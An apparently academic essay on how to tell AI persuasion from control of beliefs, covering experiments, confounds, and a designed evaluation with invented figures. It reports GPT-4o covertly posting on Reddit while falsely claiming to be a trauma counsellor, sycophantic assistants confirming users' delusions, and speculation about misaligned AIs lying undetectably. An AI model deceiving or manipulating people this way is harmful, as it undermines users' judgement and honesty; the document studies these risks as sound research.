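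The method assumes that a conversation has the same effect on people whether or not they chose it. It also needs many participants, because dividing by 20% multiplies the margin of error by five. A 4-point margin on the difference between two groups becomes a 20-point margin for those who chose the conversation. And everyone in the study has already agreed to take part in paid research, which Chen and colleagues' difficulties on Meta suggest is not typical.

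### When the other side answers

People who choose to hear an AI's argument may still hear the opposing one later. Chong and Druckman objected that most framing experiments present only one side, so they ran experiments in which people saw competing descriptions, or frames, of the same issue. They found that competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it, and that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people saw it. If this also holds for chatbots, the quality of their arguments may be more worrying than the number of accounts repeating them.

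The simplest competitive experiment has four groups, which hear nothing, the case for, the case against, or both. In the invented example, the first three groups end with 50%, 60% and 45% support. Here are two possible results for people who hear both:

| Support after hearing both sides | What the case for adds when the other side is silent | What it adds when the other side speaks |
|---|---|---|
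| 55% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 46% | 10 points | 1 point |

In the top row, each argument keeps its full effect, and the two partly cancel out. In the bottom row, the case for has almost no effect on people who also hear the case against. In both rows, people who hear both arguments end up within 5 points of the support they would have shown with no arguments at all, so a researcher who compared only these two conditions could easily miss the difference. But a campaign that stopped arguing would lose 10 points to its opponent in the top row and 1 point in the bottom row.

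To measure power to produce a chosen belief, the experiment also needs a group in which both persuaders argue against the proposal. Suppose support in that group is 43%. When the opponent argues against the proposal, the first AI can then move support between 43% and 55% in the top row, a steering range of 12 points, but only between 43% and 46% in the bottom row, a range of 3 points.

Zaller's model suggests that a persuader will have less power over people who have already heard a lot about an issue, even before an opponent replies. Someone who can recall five considerations on each side gives the favourable answer half the time. If a chatbot supplies five more in favour, this rises to 10 in 15, or 67%. After a long campaign, the same person might recall 20 on each side, and the chatbot's five would raise the share only to 25 in 45, or 56%. This may partly explain why AI moved fewer votes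 in the American presidential election than in Canadian or Polish elections.

The order and timing of the arguments matter too. In the conspiracy experiments, the correction that undid the first chatbot's effect came minutes later and told participants they had been misled. A more realistic test would be a neighbour arguing the other side from memory three weeks later. By then, much of the chatbot's effect may have faded anyway.

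### Where is the persuasion?

If AI were as powerful in elections as it is in experiments, we should see some sign of it by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. In key races, however, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

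This is weak evidence about chatbots, because spending on AI-generated advertisements tests whether AI makes better videos, not whether it wins arguments. Polls can also miss by four points because of who answers them, which could easily hide a one-point effect in either direction. They would also already include anyone the advertisements had persuaded before the pollsters called.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant because they concern conversations. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, about 17,000 of a million targeted voters would reply. If the chatbot then shifted 5% of them, as in Chen and colleagues' five-week results, it would persuade about 850 people. But persuasion may not have been the campaign's only aim, since CBS News' *Campaign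 texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

The foreign influence operations that OpenAI has caught using ChatGPT have fared no better. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the company's first report, published in 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These cases show that access to a language model does not bring an audience. They are weaker evidence about undetected operations or the newest models.

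Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, reaches a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon accepts that the experiments are sound but thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, rates present systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. AI beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention as well as winning a single conversation, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

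One of Linch's examples suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its accounts seem to have changed more minds than 98% of the forum's human users. Nobody had to read the comments, and many humans were competing to be convincing. So AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory among people who have invited counterarguments. But the other commenters were also challenging the original post, so the AI faced little opposition. It also posted false claims about itself, such as that it was a trauma counsellor. Some of its success may therefore count as control under the definition based on bypassing judgement, and an honest chatbot might have done worse.

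On the whole, the sceptics seem right about campaigns and propagandists who have to find their own audience. There is less evidence that they are right about an AI that people already consult every day.

### One assistant for everyone

Suppose that nearly everyone in a country uses the same assistant to read the news, summarise documents and answer questions about politics. Its owner could easily reach them. Opponents could still publish their arguments, but many people would learn of those arguments only through the assistant, which could shorten them, choose the weakest, or leave them out. In the invented example from earlier, chatbot A had a steering range of 70 points when chatbot B was silent and 10 points when B argued for the claim. An assistant that could keep B's arguments from users would have the wider range without arguing any better.

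*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* includes a stronger version of this worry about systems more capable than today's. Such an AI could influence someone's allies and social media as well as the person directly, and people might be unable to avoid it even if they tried. A rival AI might not help much, because it might not be able to catch the first one's lies.

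This would be serious control under two of the definitions. The owner could produce a chosen belief in people who had no other source of information. In Zaller's terms, the country would also lose the competition that exposes experts' mistakes, so even an honest owner could lead everyone into the same error.

Nobody has tested an assistant like the one in the example, which would control much of what its users read. The eight-week field experiment comes closest, since its chatbot was available for weeks and argued covertly. Its tiny effect is evidence against the idea that merely being present in people's lives gives an AI control. But that chatbot spoke only when its subject came up, and its users could still read and hear whatever they liked. Tadepalli's scepticism does not cover the example either, because he sets aside the case of an AI that runs a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

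If 100 million people used the assistant and half of them disagreed with its owner about a policy, even the field experiment's effect of 1 percentage point would win over about 500,000 people, which could decide a close referendum.

Having several assistants helps only if they differ. In *DeliberationBench*, six models from competing companies had similar effects on opinion. If the models share a mistake, people who switch between them will keep hearing it. An experiment that compared two of these assistants would find no difference, so researchers would need a comparison group that got its information elsewhere.

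### A model of elites with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what powerful people would do if changing public opinion became much cheaper. The model is not based on data from real elites or chatbots, but it predicts an outcome that an evaluation looking for one-sided persuasion would miss.

In the model, an elite needs majority support to carry out a policy and can pay to change the share of people who support it. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite knows which policy it wants now but not which it will want later.

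For example, suppose that shifting support by *x* percentage points costs the elite *x*²/100, so that 10 points cost 1 and 20 points cost 4. Getting the policy it wants is worth 4. The elite now wants a new railway, which 60% of the public supports. Next year there is an even chance that it will want to cancel the railway. It would then have to lower support to 50%, the level at which the model lets the elite decide either way.

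If the elite does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of having to pay 1 next year, so its expected cost is 0.5. If it lowers support to 57% now, it pays 0.09 and has a 50% chance of having to pay another 0.49 next year to shift support by 7 more points, so its expected cost is about 0.34. The elite therefore does better by paying now to weaken support for a railway it currently wants.

Kunievsky calls this tendency a "polarization pull", where polarisation means how close the public is to an even split. An evenly divided public is the cheapest to steer. If persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite can also afford to steer publics that used to be too united. In the example, the elite will pay for a shift of at most 20 points. If every shift cost a quarter as much, it would pay for up to 40.

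When two opposed elites take turns in power, each has mixed incentives, because a public that is easy to move also helps its rival. An elite that expects to lose power may therefore try to leave opinion where changing it would cost its rival too much. In the example, a rival that wanted to cancel the railway would not pay to reduce support if it were above 70%. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, support would have to be above 90% to be safe. Depending on where opinion starts, cheaper persuasion can push the public towards an even split or towards agreement.

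The elite in this model has power in the second sense, and it may use it in ways that are hard to detect. A fall in support from 60% to 57% looks like failure to researchers who assume that the elite wants the railway to be popular.

The model assumes that an elite can buy any change in opinion at some price, that AI is lowering that price, and that the public cannot refuse to listen. Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the real cost lies in getting people to listen. Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation, while finding someone to talk with it through unpaid Meta advertisements cost $3.63.

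## Do changed answers show changed beliefs?

Suppose a woman rates her support for a new tax at 40 out of 100, talks with a chatbot that argues for the tax, and then rates her support at 55. The chatbot may have changed her mind. But she may also have given the answer she thought the researchers wanted, or picked a higher number because the chatbot's arguments were the last ones she heard. Or she may have picked 40 carelessly the first time. Researchers call these alternative explanations confounds. Some make a persuader look more powerful than it is, and others make it look less powerful.

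### Answers that please the researchers

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want. Persuasion experiments seem especially prone to this. A participant who answers a question about a tax, hears ten minutes of arguments for it, and then gets the same question again can easily guess the study's purpose.

A demand effect doesn't bias a comparison if it is equally large in both groups, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth point out in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017). In AI persuasion experiments, it may be larger in the group that talks about the issue, because the comparison group often talks about something like travel, which gives no clue about the answer the researchers want. Any demand effect would then make the AI look more persuasive. For the steering range, demand effects in the two directions add together.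 If 2% of people give the answer they think the researchers want after the conversation for a proposal, and another 2% do so after the conversation against it, the range grows by 4 percentage points although nobody's belief has changed.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, the effects were no larger among those told the hypothesis. Even a bonus of 25 cents for giving the expected answer changed the results in only some of the experiments. Inattention seems to be part of the reason, since many people could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it.

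That is reassuring, but these were short surveys, such as a choice between two news items, and the aim of a persuasive conversation is much more obvious. De Quidt and his co-authors found more compliance in economic games with about 19,000 participants. They told some participants that choosing a higher number than usual would do the researchers a favour, and told others the same about a lower number. The two groups' choices differed by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. When the researchers only said which result they expected, the difference was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations.

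For comparison, the single open conversation in Kalla's eight-week field experiment shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In the worst case, demand could explain most of that effect and much of the difference between the open conversation and the covert chatbot, which gave participants few clues about the study's purpose. But the worst case is unlikely. When researchers in the United Kingdom disclosed that a chatbot was meant to persuade, its effect shrank, but it should have grown if participants were trying to please the researchers. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the likely impact of demand is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

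Where doubt remains, researchers can create demand on purpose and see how much it matters. Here are invented results for support for a proposal:

| | Told that researchers expect less support | Told nothing | Told that researchers expect more support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| AI argues for the proposal | 57% | 60% | 63% |

The ordinary estimate of the AI's effect is 10 points. If the hints are at least as strong as any pressure people already felt, the effect without demand is between 5 points (57% − 52%) and 15 points (63% − 48%). In that case, the AI influenced some answers for a reason other than demand.

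### Answers that people do not mean

People may also support their side by giving answers they do not believe. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment by Bullock and colleagues in which bonuses of a few cents halved the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Many of those partisans presumably knew the right answer, or knew that they didn't know it, but gave the answer that favored their party when no bonus was offered.

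In Roush and Sood's *An Unclear Gap* (2026), Americans saw figures showing small falls in unemployment and inflation, and said whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama, a Democrat, or the Republican Congress. People rated the same figures less favourably when the question mentioned the opposing party. On a scale where "better" is 100, "the same" is 50 and "worse" is 0, the differences were between 5.2 and 9.5 points. The largest is equivalent to about one person in five moving down one step, such as from "better" to "the same".

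Nobody in that experiment argued for anything. A chatbot that merely mentions a political party could shift answers in the same way, and researchers might mistake this for persuasion. Insincere answers can also hide influence. A Republican who comes to believe a chatbot's claim that inflation fell under a Democratic president may still tell a pollster that it rose.

For factual questions, researchers can pay people for correct answers. They can't do this for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a tax is fair. They can also measure what people do, since acting usually takes more effort than moving a slider. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models argued for real petitions. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website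 and entered their name and email address. Compared with people who talked with an AI about a neutral topic, those who heard the argument were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

However, signatures are a poor check on beliefs. The AI conversations affected signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and affected attitudes mainly among people who did not. A supporter may therefore have signed because of the conversation without changing her beliefs. People may also sign to please the researchers.

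The conditions that changed attitudes most were also not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The contrast was clearer for instructions to supply information, which in the second experiment were among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. An evaluator who wants to know about belief therefore can't measure actions instead of asking questions, and has to do both.

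### Answers built from whatever is in mind

Suppose a man can recall four reasons to support a tax and four to oppose it, and a chatbot gives him four more reasons to support it. In Zaller's model, his chance of saying he supports the tax rises from 50% to 67%, but falls to 56% a week later if he recalls only one of the new reasons. His answer right after the conversation was sincere, and the conversation caused it, but the chatbot left him with little lasting belief.

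Asking participants for their views right after the conversation overstates lasting influence. Asking again later shows how much of the effect has faded, but not why. Researchers can test the cause more directly by having a random half of participants write down the best reasons they know on each side just before the final question. If the chatbot's effect is much smaller in that half than in the other, much of it came from which reasons were freshest in participants' minds.

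Someone who accepts Zaller's model could object that people have no settled belief for their answers to misrepresent, and on most political questions this may be right. An evaluator can address this by reporting how long after the conversation, and in what setting, people answered, and by measuring the informed baseline in the same way. Otherwise the evaluator might compare answers one group gave just after talking to a chatbot with answers another group gave once it had begun to forget its briefing.

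### People who leave

Randomly assigned groups start out alike but may become different if some people leave. Suppose an AI argues for a proposal with 1,000 people, half of whom support it, and changes nobody's mind. If a fifth of the opponents get annoyed and leave, 500 supporters and 400 opponents remain. Measured support is then 56%, compared with 50% in a comparison group that talked about pets and stayed to the end.

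Drop-out can also hide influence, for example if the people convinced earliest leave because they see no reason to continue. If control means the power to produce a chosen belief, someone who leaves unconvinced has resisted the AI, and an evaluation that ignores such people overstates how reliably the AI persuades.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, analysed 255 completed conversations, so their results do not cover anyone who gave up. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, excluded ten people who scored below 50% on a fact-checking task in which the AI was always right. If the score was based on final answers, this rule would tend to remove people who ignored the AI. Excluding ten people can have made little difference with 304 left, but the same rule could badly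 distort a study that excluded more. It is much safer to exclude people for something they did before the treatment began, such as failing an attention check in the opening survey.

Researchers can also keep everyone in the analysis and calculate the lowest and highest possible levels of support. In the example, support among the 1,000 is 50% if all 100 people who left without a final answer opposed the proposal, and 60% if all of them supported it. The AI's effect is therefore somewhere between zero and 10 points, so the apparent 6-point increase doesn't establish that the AI raised support.

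### Where the scale stops and what it adds up

A person who starts at 95 on a scale that ends at 100 can move up by only 5 points. Such ceilings hide influence on people who already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether a ceiling explained why attitudes moved mainly among non-supporters, and found that it did not.

Moore and colleagues avoid the ceiling by letting each person's first answer decide which side the AI takes. If the answer is 50 or below, the AI argues for the claim, and otherwise it argues against. This leaves plenty of room for answers to move but creates another problem. Suppose a woman has no firm view and might say anything between 40 and 60. If she happens to say 60, the AI argues against the claim, and her next answer will probably be lower even if the AI says nothing. The reverse happens if she says 40, so in both cases the AI would appear to have persuaded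 her. A comparison group scored by the same rule corrects for this, because its answers drift back in the same way.

Averages also combine different kinds of change. Wu and colleagues asked each participant to judge 24 claims before and after reading a short AI response, and sorted the results into five outcomes. They sorted them twice, once according to the side the AI took and once according to the side the participant thought it took.

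| Outcome | By the AI's actual side | By the side participants thought it took |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Already agreed, and became surer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| No change | 22.1% | about 22% |
| Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Nearly three-fifths of the answers moved towards the AI, but about half of that movement came from people who already agreed and became surer. A persuader that could only reinforce existing opinions would not affect which opinions people hold. The last row also gives a reason for caution about the first. Some people moved away because they had misread the AI, but others moved away from what they thought it said, and some of that movement was probably noise. Noise will also have moved some people towards the AI. Every participant saw AI responses, so the study can't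 show how many would have moved without them.

The design of the scale can also affect the results. Wu and colleagues' slider could not be set to 50, so a person with no opinion had to pick a side, and a move from 49 to 51 counted as a switch. The slider also marked the earlier answer, which may have made some people reluctant to move far from it. Allowing "don't know" and reporting the outcomes separately would solve most of these problems.

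### What the comparison group was doing

A comparison group should differ from the treated group only in the thing under test. If the two groups answer at different times, the news or the mix of participants may also differ. Moore and colleagues collected data from some of their groups in different periods, and warn against comparing those groups closely for this reason. Randomly assigning participants to groups within the same week prevents this problem.

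Attention to the issue is harder to match between groups. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the people who talked with an AI about a neutral topic chatted for a similar time but did not spend it thinking about the petition. Seven minutes of thinking about nuclear disarmament on their own might have made some people more supportive of it and others less. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of the AI's arguments with the effect of paying attention to the issue. To separate them, researchers could add a group that discusses the same issue with an AI that takes no side.

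If one group hears 30 facts from an AI and the other hears none, the facts, the conversation or both could explain the difference in their answers. Giving the second group one-sided information cards partly solves this problem, because they read arguments without talking to an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a comparison with even less information. Participants answered science and logic questions that had correct answers, then either discussed some of them with an AI or read one line giving the AI's answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the one-line hints, so learning the AI's answer cannot explain the whole effect.

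Their experiments also show that persuasion depends heavily on what participants know about the persuader. Each person had five conversations, and the first four gave the AI a good or bad record. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. An AI that argues for falsehoods therefore looks much more persuasive when people have no way to find out that it is wrong. Both results are valid, but an evaluator has to decide which situation is more like ordinary use. In politics or medicine, people often wait years for feedback or never get it.

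### When the user leads the assistant

In an experiment, the researchers decide which side the AI takes. In ordinary use, the user may decide it unintentionally, because assistants tend to agree with their users. This tendency, called sycophancy, creates a problem of reverse causation. If a user and their assistant agree, either may have influenced the other. The same problem arises in studying elite influence on public opinion, because politicians may say what voters already think.

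Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant whether their landlord is cheating them. Of these, 600 already think so and 400 think not, and their wording shows which. The assistant tells the 600 that their suspicion is probably right and the 400 that there is probably an innocent explanation. Every user ends up agreeing with the assistant without having changed their mind, but someone who saw only the final opinions might conclude that the assistant controlled all 1,000 beliefs.

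The assistant may still have influenced some of them. Suppose researchers randomly gave a similar group of 1,000 people an assistant that asked for evidence before taking a view, and only 450 of them ended up suspicious. Then 15% of the agreeable assistant's users would have stayed suspicious because of it, even though none of their answers changed. So an assistant's agreement with its users makes its power to choose their beliefs look greater than it is, and can also hide its power to preserve the beliefs they already have.

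How much this matters depends on the definition of control. If control means producing a belief the assistant chose, the agreeable assistant does not control the user's belief, because it would have supported the opposite view in a user who leaned the other way. But by Zaller's definition, it may exert control by keeping people from the opinion they would hold if well informed. And if its flattery leads them not to check the landlord's accounts, it weakens their judgement.

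### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million real conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, led the study. To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones.

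Sharma and colleagues say that people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information.

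Severe potential of this kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, such as saying that the assistant had opened their eyes or acting on a conspiracy theory.

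The usual pattern fits reverse causation, at least at the start. Users typically brought a suspicion, asked the assistant to confirm it, and built on the confirmation they got. The assistant seldom invented the false belief. In the persecution stories, for instance, users began with odd events at work or on social media and treated each confirmation as further proof. By the end, some held far more elaborate beliefs than they had arrived with, and the assistant may well have contributed to that change.

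A reader cannot tell from a transcript whether the conversation changed the user's beliefs. The reader can see who mentioned a claim first, which is useful, but not what the same user would have believed after talking with a more sceptical assistant, a friend, or nobody. People in distress may be more likely both to hold the beliefs being studied and to have long conversations about them, so the two would be correlated even if the conversations had no effect. A transcript also contains only the user's side of a quarrel. If the assistant agrees that a user's husband is manipulative, a rater cannot tell from the text whether he is.

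Sharma and colleagues call their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, since people can be misled without saying so, or regret something later without telling the assistant. This is reasonable as a claim about how often people end up misled, but the assistant may have caused fewer distorted beliefs than the figures count, because some of the people counted might have reached the same beliefs without it.

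The same caution applies to changes over time. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. New models came out during the increase, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

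Those ratings also suggest a slower way for users to lead an assistant. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with disempowerment potential. If a developer trains a model on users' approval, their wish for agreement could shape what the model says to everyone. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a system that scores responses for training, it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged responses with disempowerment potential.

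To find out what effect the assistant has, researchers would have to vary its behaviour at random. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, along with interviews and studies that follow people across several conversations. For example, a trial could assign users with the same initial belief to an assistant that agrees, one that stays neutral or one that asks for evidence, then compare their beliefs a month later.

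### Following a belief turn by turn

Randomisation shows whether a conversation changed beliefs on average, but not when during the conversation they changed. Moore and colleagues built a system, PersuasionTrace, to track this. Each participant rates a claim from 0 to 100, discusses it with GPT-5, and rates it again after every message from the AI. Participants in the comparison group rate a claim in the same way but discuss something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

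A statistical method sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs changed. One group of 44 hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side. The other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back, ending about 44 points closer. An ordinary experiment would have given an average of roughly 23 points, though almost nobody moved by that amount. But the method divides people into groups whether or not distinct types exist, and Moore and colleagues say the division mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

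Ratings drifted back even though the AI was still arguing. A final rating alone would have missed both the largest shift and the drift back. Researchers could also use ratings taken during the conversation to learn what people who dropped out believed shortly before they left.

Such ratings do not rule out reverse causation within a conversation, because the AI chooses its next message after reading the person's last one. In one group of 32 people, those who heard more appeals to authority changed their answers less. Moore and colleagues found the same association in an older set of 750 debates. Perhaps such appeals put people off, but the AI may also have turned to them when other arguments had failed. Researchers would have to assign the type of argument at random to distinguish these explanations.

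Asking repeatedly may also change the answers. Moore and colleagues note that people may try to look consistent, which would hide influence. Frequent questions also make the study's purpose obvious and might prompt people to think harder than in ordinary use. An evaluator can check for these effects by questioning a random half of participants only before and after the conversation. The comparison with unrelated conversations also needs more people, since the group sizes that Moore and colleagues report seem to leave only nine in that condition.

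### Can simulated people replace participants?

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, and exposing people to a skilled manipulator is risky. Many researchers therefore have one language model try to persuade another that plays a person. Moore and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing three simulated targets. The first was an ordinary language model told to play a person. The second was also given a diagram of how beliefs on the topic depend on one another. The third kept linked probabilities. It split each message into claims and used them to adjust the probabilities by a fixed rule before replying.

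The two ordinary simulations failed in two ways that matter for measuring control. They moved further when a persuader merely repeated that the claim was true (or false) than when GPT-5 argued for it (or against it). In one case about internet censorship, the simulated person's rating rose from 3 to 92 under repetition but barely moved under GPT-5's arguments. The simulations could also be far easier to push one way than the other. One target started out almost certain that felons should not regain the vote, and GPT-5 brought it to 93 out of 100 in favour. When the same target started out almost certain that they should, GPT-5 could not move it at all. A steering range measured on such a target would depend more on the simulator than on the persuader.

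The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. The persuader that only repeated itself ranked first or second out of six against the ordinary simulations, ahead of most leading models, but last against the target with linked probabilities.

That target seems better, but the evidence for it is limited. Its conversations scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real ones and about 64 for the ordinary simulations, but another language model assigned these scores. When Moore and colleagues checked predictions against what 76 real people ended up believing on one topic, all three simulators did about equally well. They also assumed that people would resist the repetitive persuader, without testing it on people. That assumption is probably right for political claims, although a bare statement from a source with a good record can be good evidence.

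Simulated participants can reasonably stand in for people in studies of the persuader's behaviour, such as whether a model will agree to promote a false claim or how often it invents evidence when someone objects. They can also help researchers choose which instructions to test on people. They cannot yet show how far people's beliefs would move, which of two models is more persuasive, or whether people would stay in the conversation. Simulated participants don't get bored and leave unless they are programmed to, and they have no life after the conversation in which other people might change their minds.

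### Which definition does each confound threaten?

Most of these problems can affect any measurement of influence, but each does the most damage to a particular definition of control.

| Confound | Usual effect on apparent control | Definition it threatens most |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effects | Inflates it | Power to produce a chosen belief, because obliging answers widen the steering range at both ends |
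| Insincere answers | Either | Departure from informed belief, because people may know the facts and not say so |
| Answers built from what is in mind | Inflates lasting control | Power to produce a chosen belief, because the persuader may have produced only an answer |
| Drop-out | Usually inflates it | Power to produce a chosen belief, because people who leave are failures that nobody counts |
| Scale ceilings | Hides it | Power to produce a chosen belief, because one end of the steering range looks too short |
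| Merged outcomes | Either | Power to produce a chosen belief, because reinforcement passes for conversion |
| Comparison groups with less attention or information | Usually inflates it | Bypassing of judgement, because the effect of thinking or learning passes for manipulation |
| An assistant that agrees with its user | Inflates power to choose beliefs, hides power to preserve them | Power to produce a chosen belief, because the user may have done the choosing |
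| Repeated questions during a conversation | Probably hides it | Bypassing of judgement, because the questions may prompt the thinking that a manipulator would avoid |
| Simulated participants | Either | Power to produce a chosen belief, because the steering range may belong to the simulator |

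## An evaluation that could tell influence from control

Researchers have most of the methods they need to tell influence from control, but no experiment described so far has combined them. The evaluation below is an illustration, and its results are invented.

Suppose the subject is a deposit scheme for drinks bottles, in which shoppers pay a little extra for each bottle and get that money back when they return it. The factual question is whether such schemes have reduced litter where they exist. The value question is whether introducing one would be fair, even though some people would find it hard to return their bottles. Participants answer yes or no to both. The subject is deliberately dull because the AI will mislead some participants, and a mistaken belief about bottles does little harm.

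### Who gets what

Participants answer both questions at the start, and researchers then randomly assign them to eight groups:

| Group | What happens | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | They go straight to the final questions | 1,570 |
| Balanced information | They read a briefing on both sides | 1,570 |
| AI for | An AI argues for the scheme | 3,140 |
| AI for, then rival | The same, then they read a campaigner's case against it | 3,140 |
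| AI against | The AI argues against the scheme | 3,140 |
| AI against, then rival | The same, then they read the campaigner's case against it | 3,140 |
| Free to decline, AI for | They can talk with the AI or do something else | 1,570 |
| Free to decline, AI against | They can talk with the AI or do something else | 1,570 |

The campaigner opposes the scheme whichever side the AI takes, so researchers can change the AI's target without changing its opponent and see how much choice the AI still has over what people believe. People who are free to decline decide whether to accept before they know which side the AI will take. The same kinds of people should therefore accept in both groups.

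Everyone answers the questions again straight away, and once more a month later. After answering the last time, they get a £1 bonus, which they can keep or give to a group that campaigns for or against such schemes. The bonus comes after the questions because people who have just given money to a cause may feel they ought to agree with it.

Researchers then correct the AI's false claims and ask the questions a final time. They could copy the method of Costello and colleagues, who gave a fresh model the whole conversation, including the first model's instructions, and told it to rebut each false claim.

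### What each comparison estimates

The difference between an AI group and the group with no conversation estimates the AI's average influence, but not how many people moved in each direction.

To measure control as departure from informed belief, researchers need two differences: the AI group minus the group with no conversation, and the AI group minus the group that read the briefing. If both have the same sign, the AI has moved average opinion away from the informed baseline or past it, by the smaller of the two differences. In the earlier invented experiment, the AI arguing against the proposal left support 5 points lower than no conversation and 13 points lower than balanced information. It is therefore responsible for 5 points of the 13-point gap, and the other 8 existed without it. The experiment can't establish how many people the AI led away from their own informed opinion.

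If control is defined as the power to produce a chosen belief, the main estimate is the steering range. Researchers can calculate it with no rival, with the rival, and among people who are free to decline the conversation. If 20% of those people accept and the two free-choice groups end 3 points apart, the steering range among people who accept is 3 divided by 0.2, or 15 points. These estimates don't identify the steerable share exactly, but they bound it tightly if the steering range is close to 100 points.

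This evaluation mostly can't identify control if control means bypassing people's judgement. If people drop a belief when they learn which claims were false, some of the AI's effect probably depended on those claims, but they may also be reacting to the discovery that the AI misled them. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, all participants had a corrective conversation after an AI had argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The correction reversed the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories and preserved the effect of arguing against them. General distrust of the first AI would probably have weakened both effects, so participants seem to have responded to the content of the corrections.

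A correction can't reveal pressure or flattery that involved no false claims. To estimate the effect of these tactics, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to an AI instructed to use only honest arguments. One such group for each side would add 3,140 people to the study.

### How many people?

With too few participants, chance differences between groups can hide a real effect. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They usually accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none.

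An estimate counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. For 80% of estimates to pass that mark, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. For a difference *d* between two groups with shares pA and pB, this gives

people per group = 2.8² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / *d*².

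When both proportions are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25. For a difference of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group.

To find out whether the rival reduces the AI's steering range by 5 points, researchers have to compare one difference with another. Four groups now contribute chance variation:

people per group = 2.8² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / *d*².

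That comes to 7.85 × 1 / 0.0025, or about 3,140 per group. The four groups together need about 12,560 people, four times as many as a comparison of two groups.

Detecting smaller effects requires much larger samples. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) considers a difference between differences half as large as the main effect. In this evaluation, that would be 2.5 points, and detecting it would take about 50,000 people across the four groups. If researchers split the 3,140 people from the simple comparison across four groups, they would have only a 10% chance of detecting it. Estimates that reached significance would, on average, be more than three times too large.

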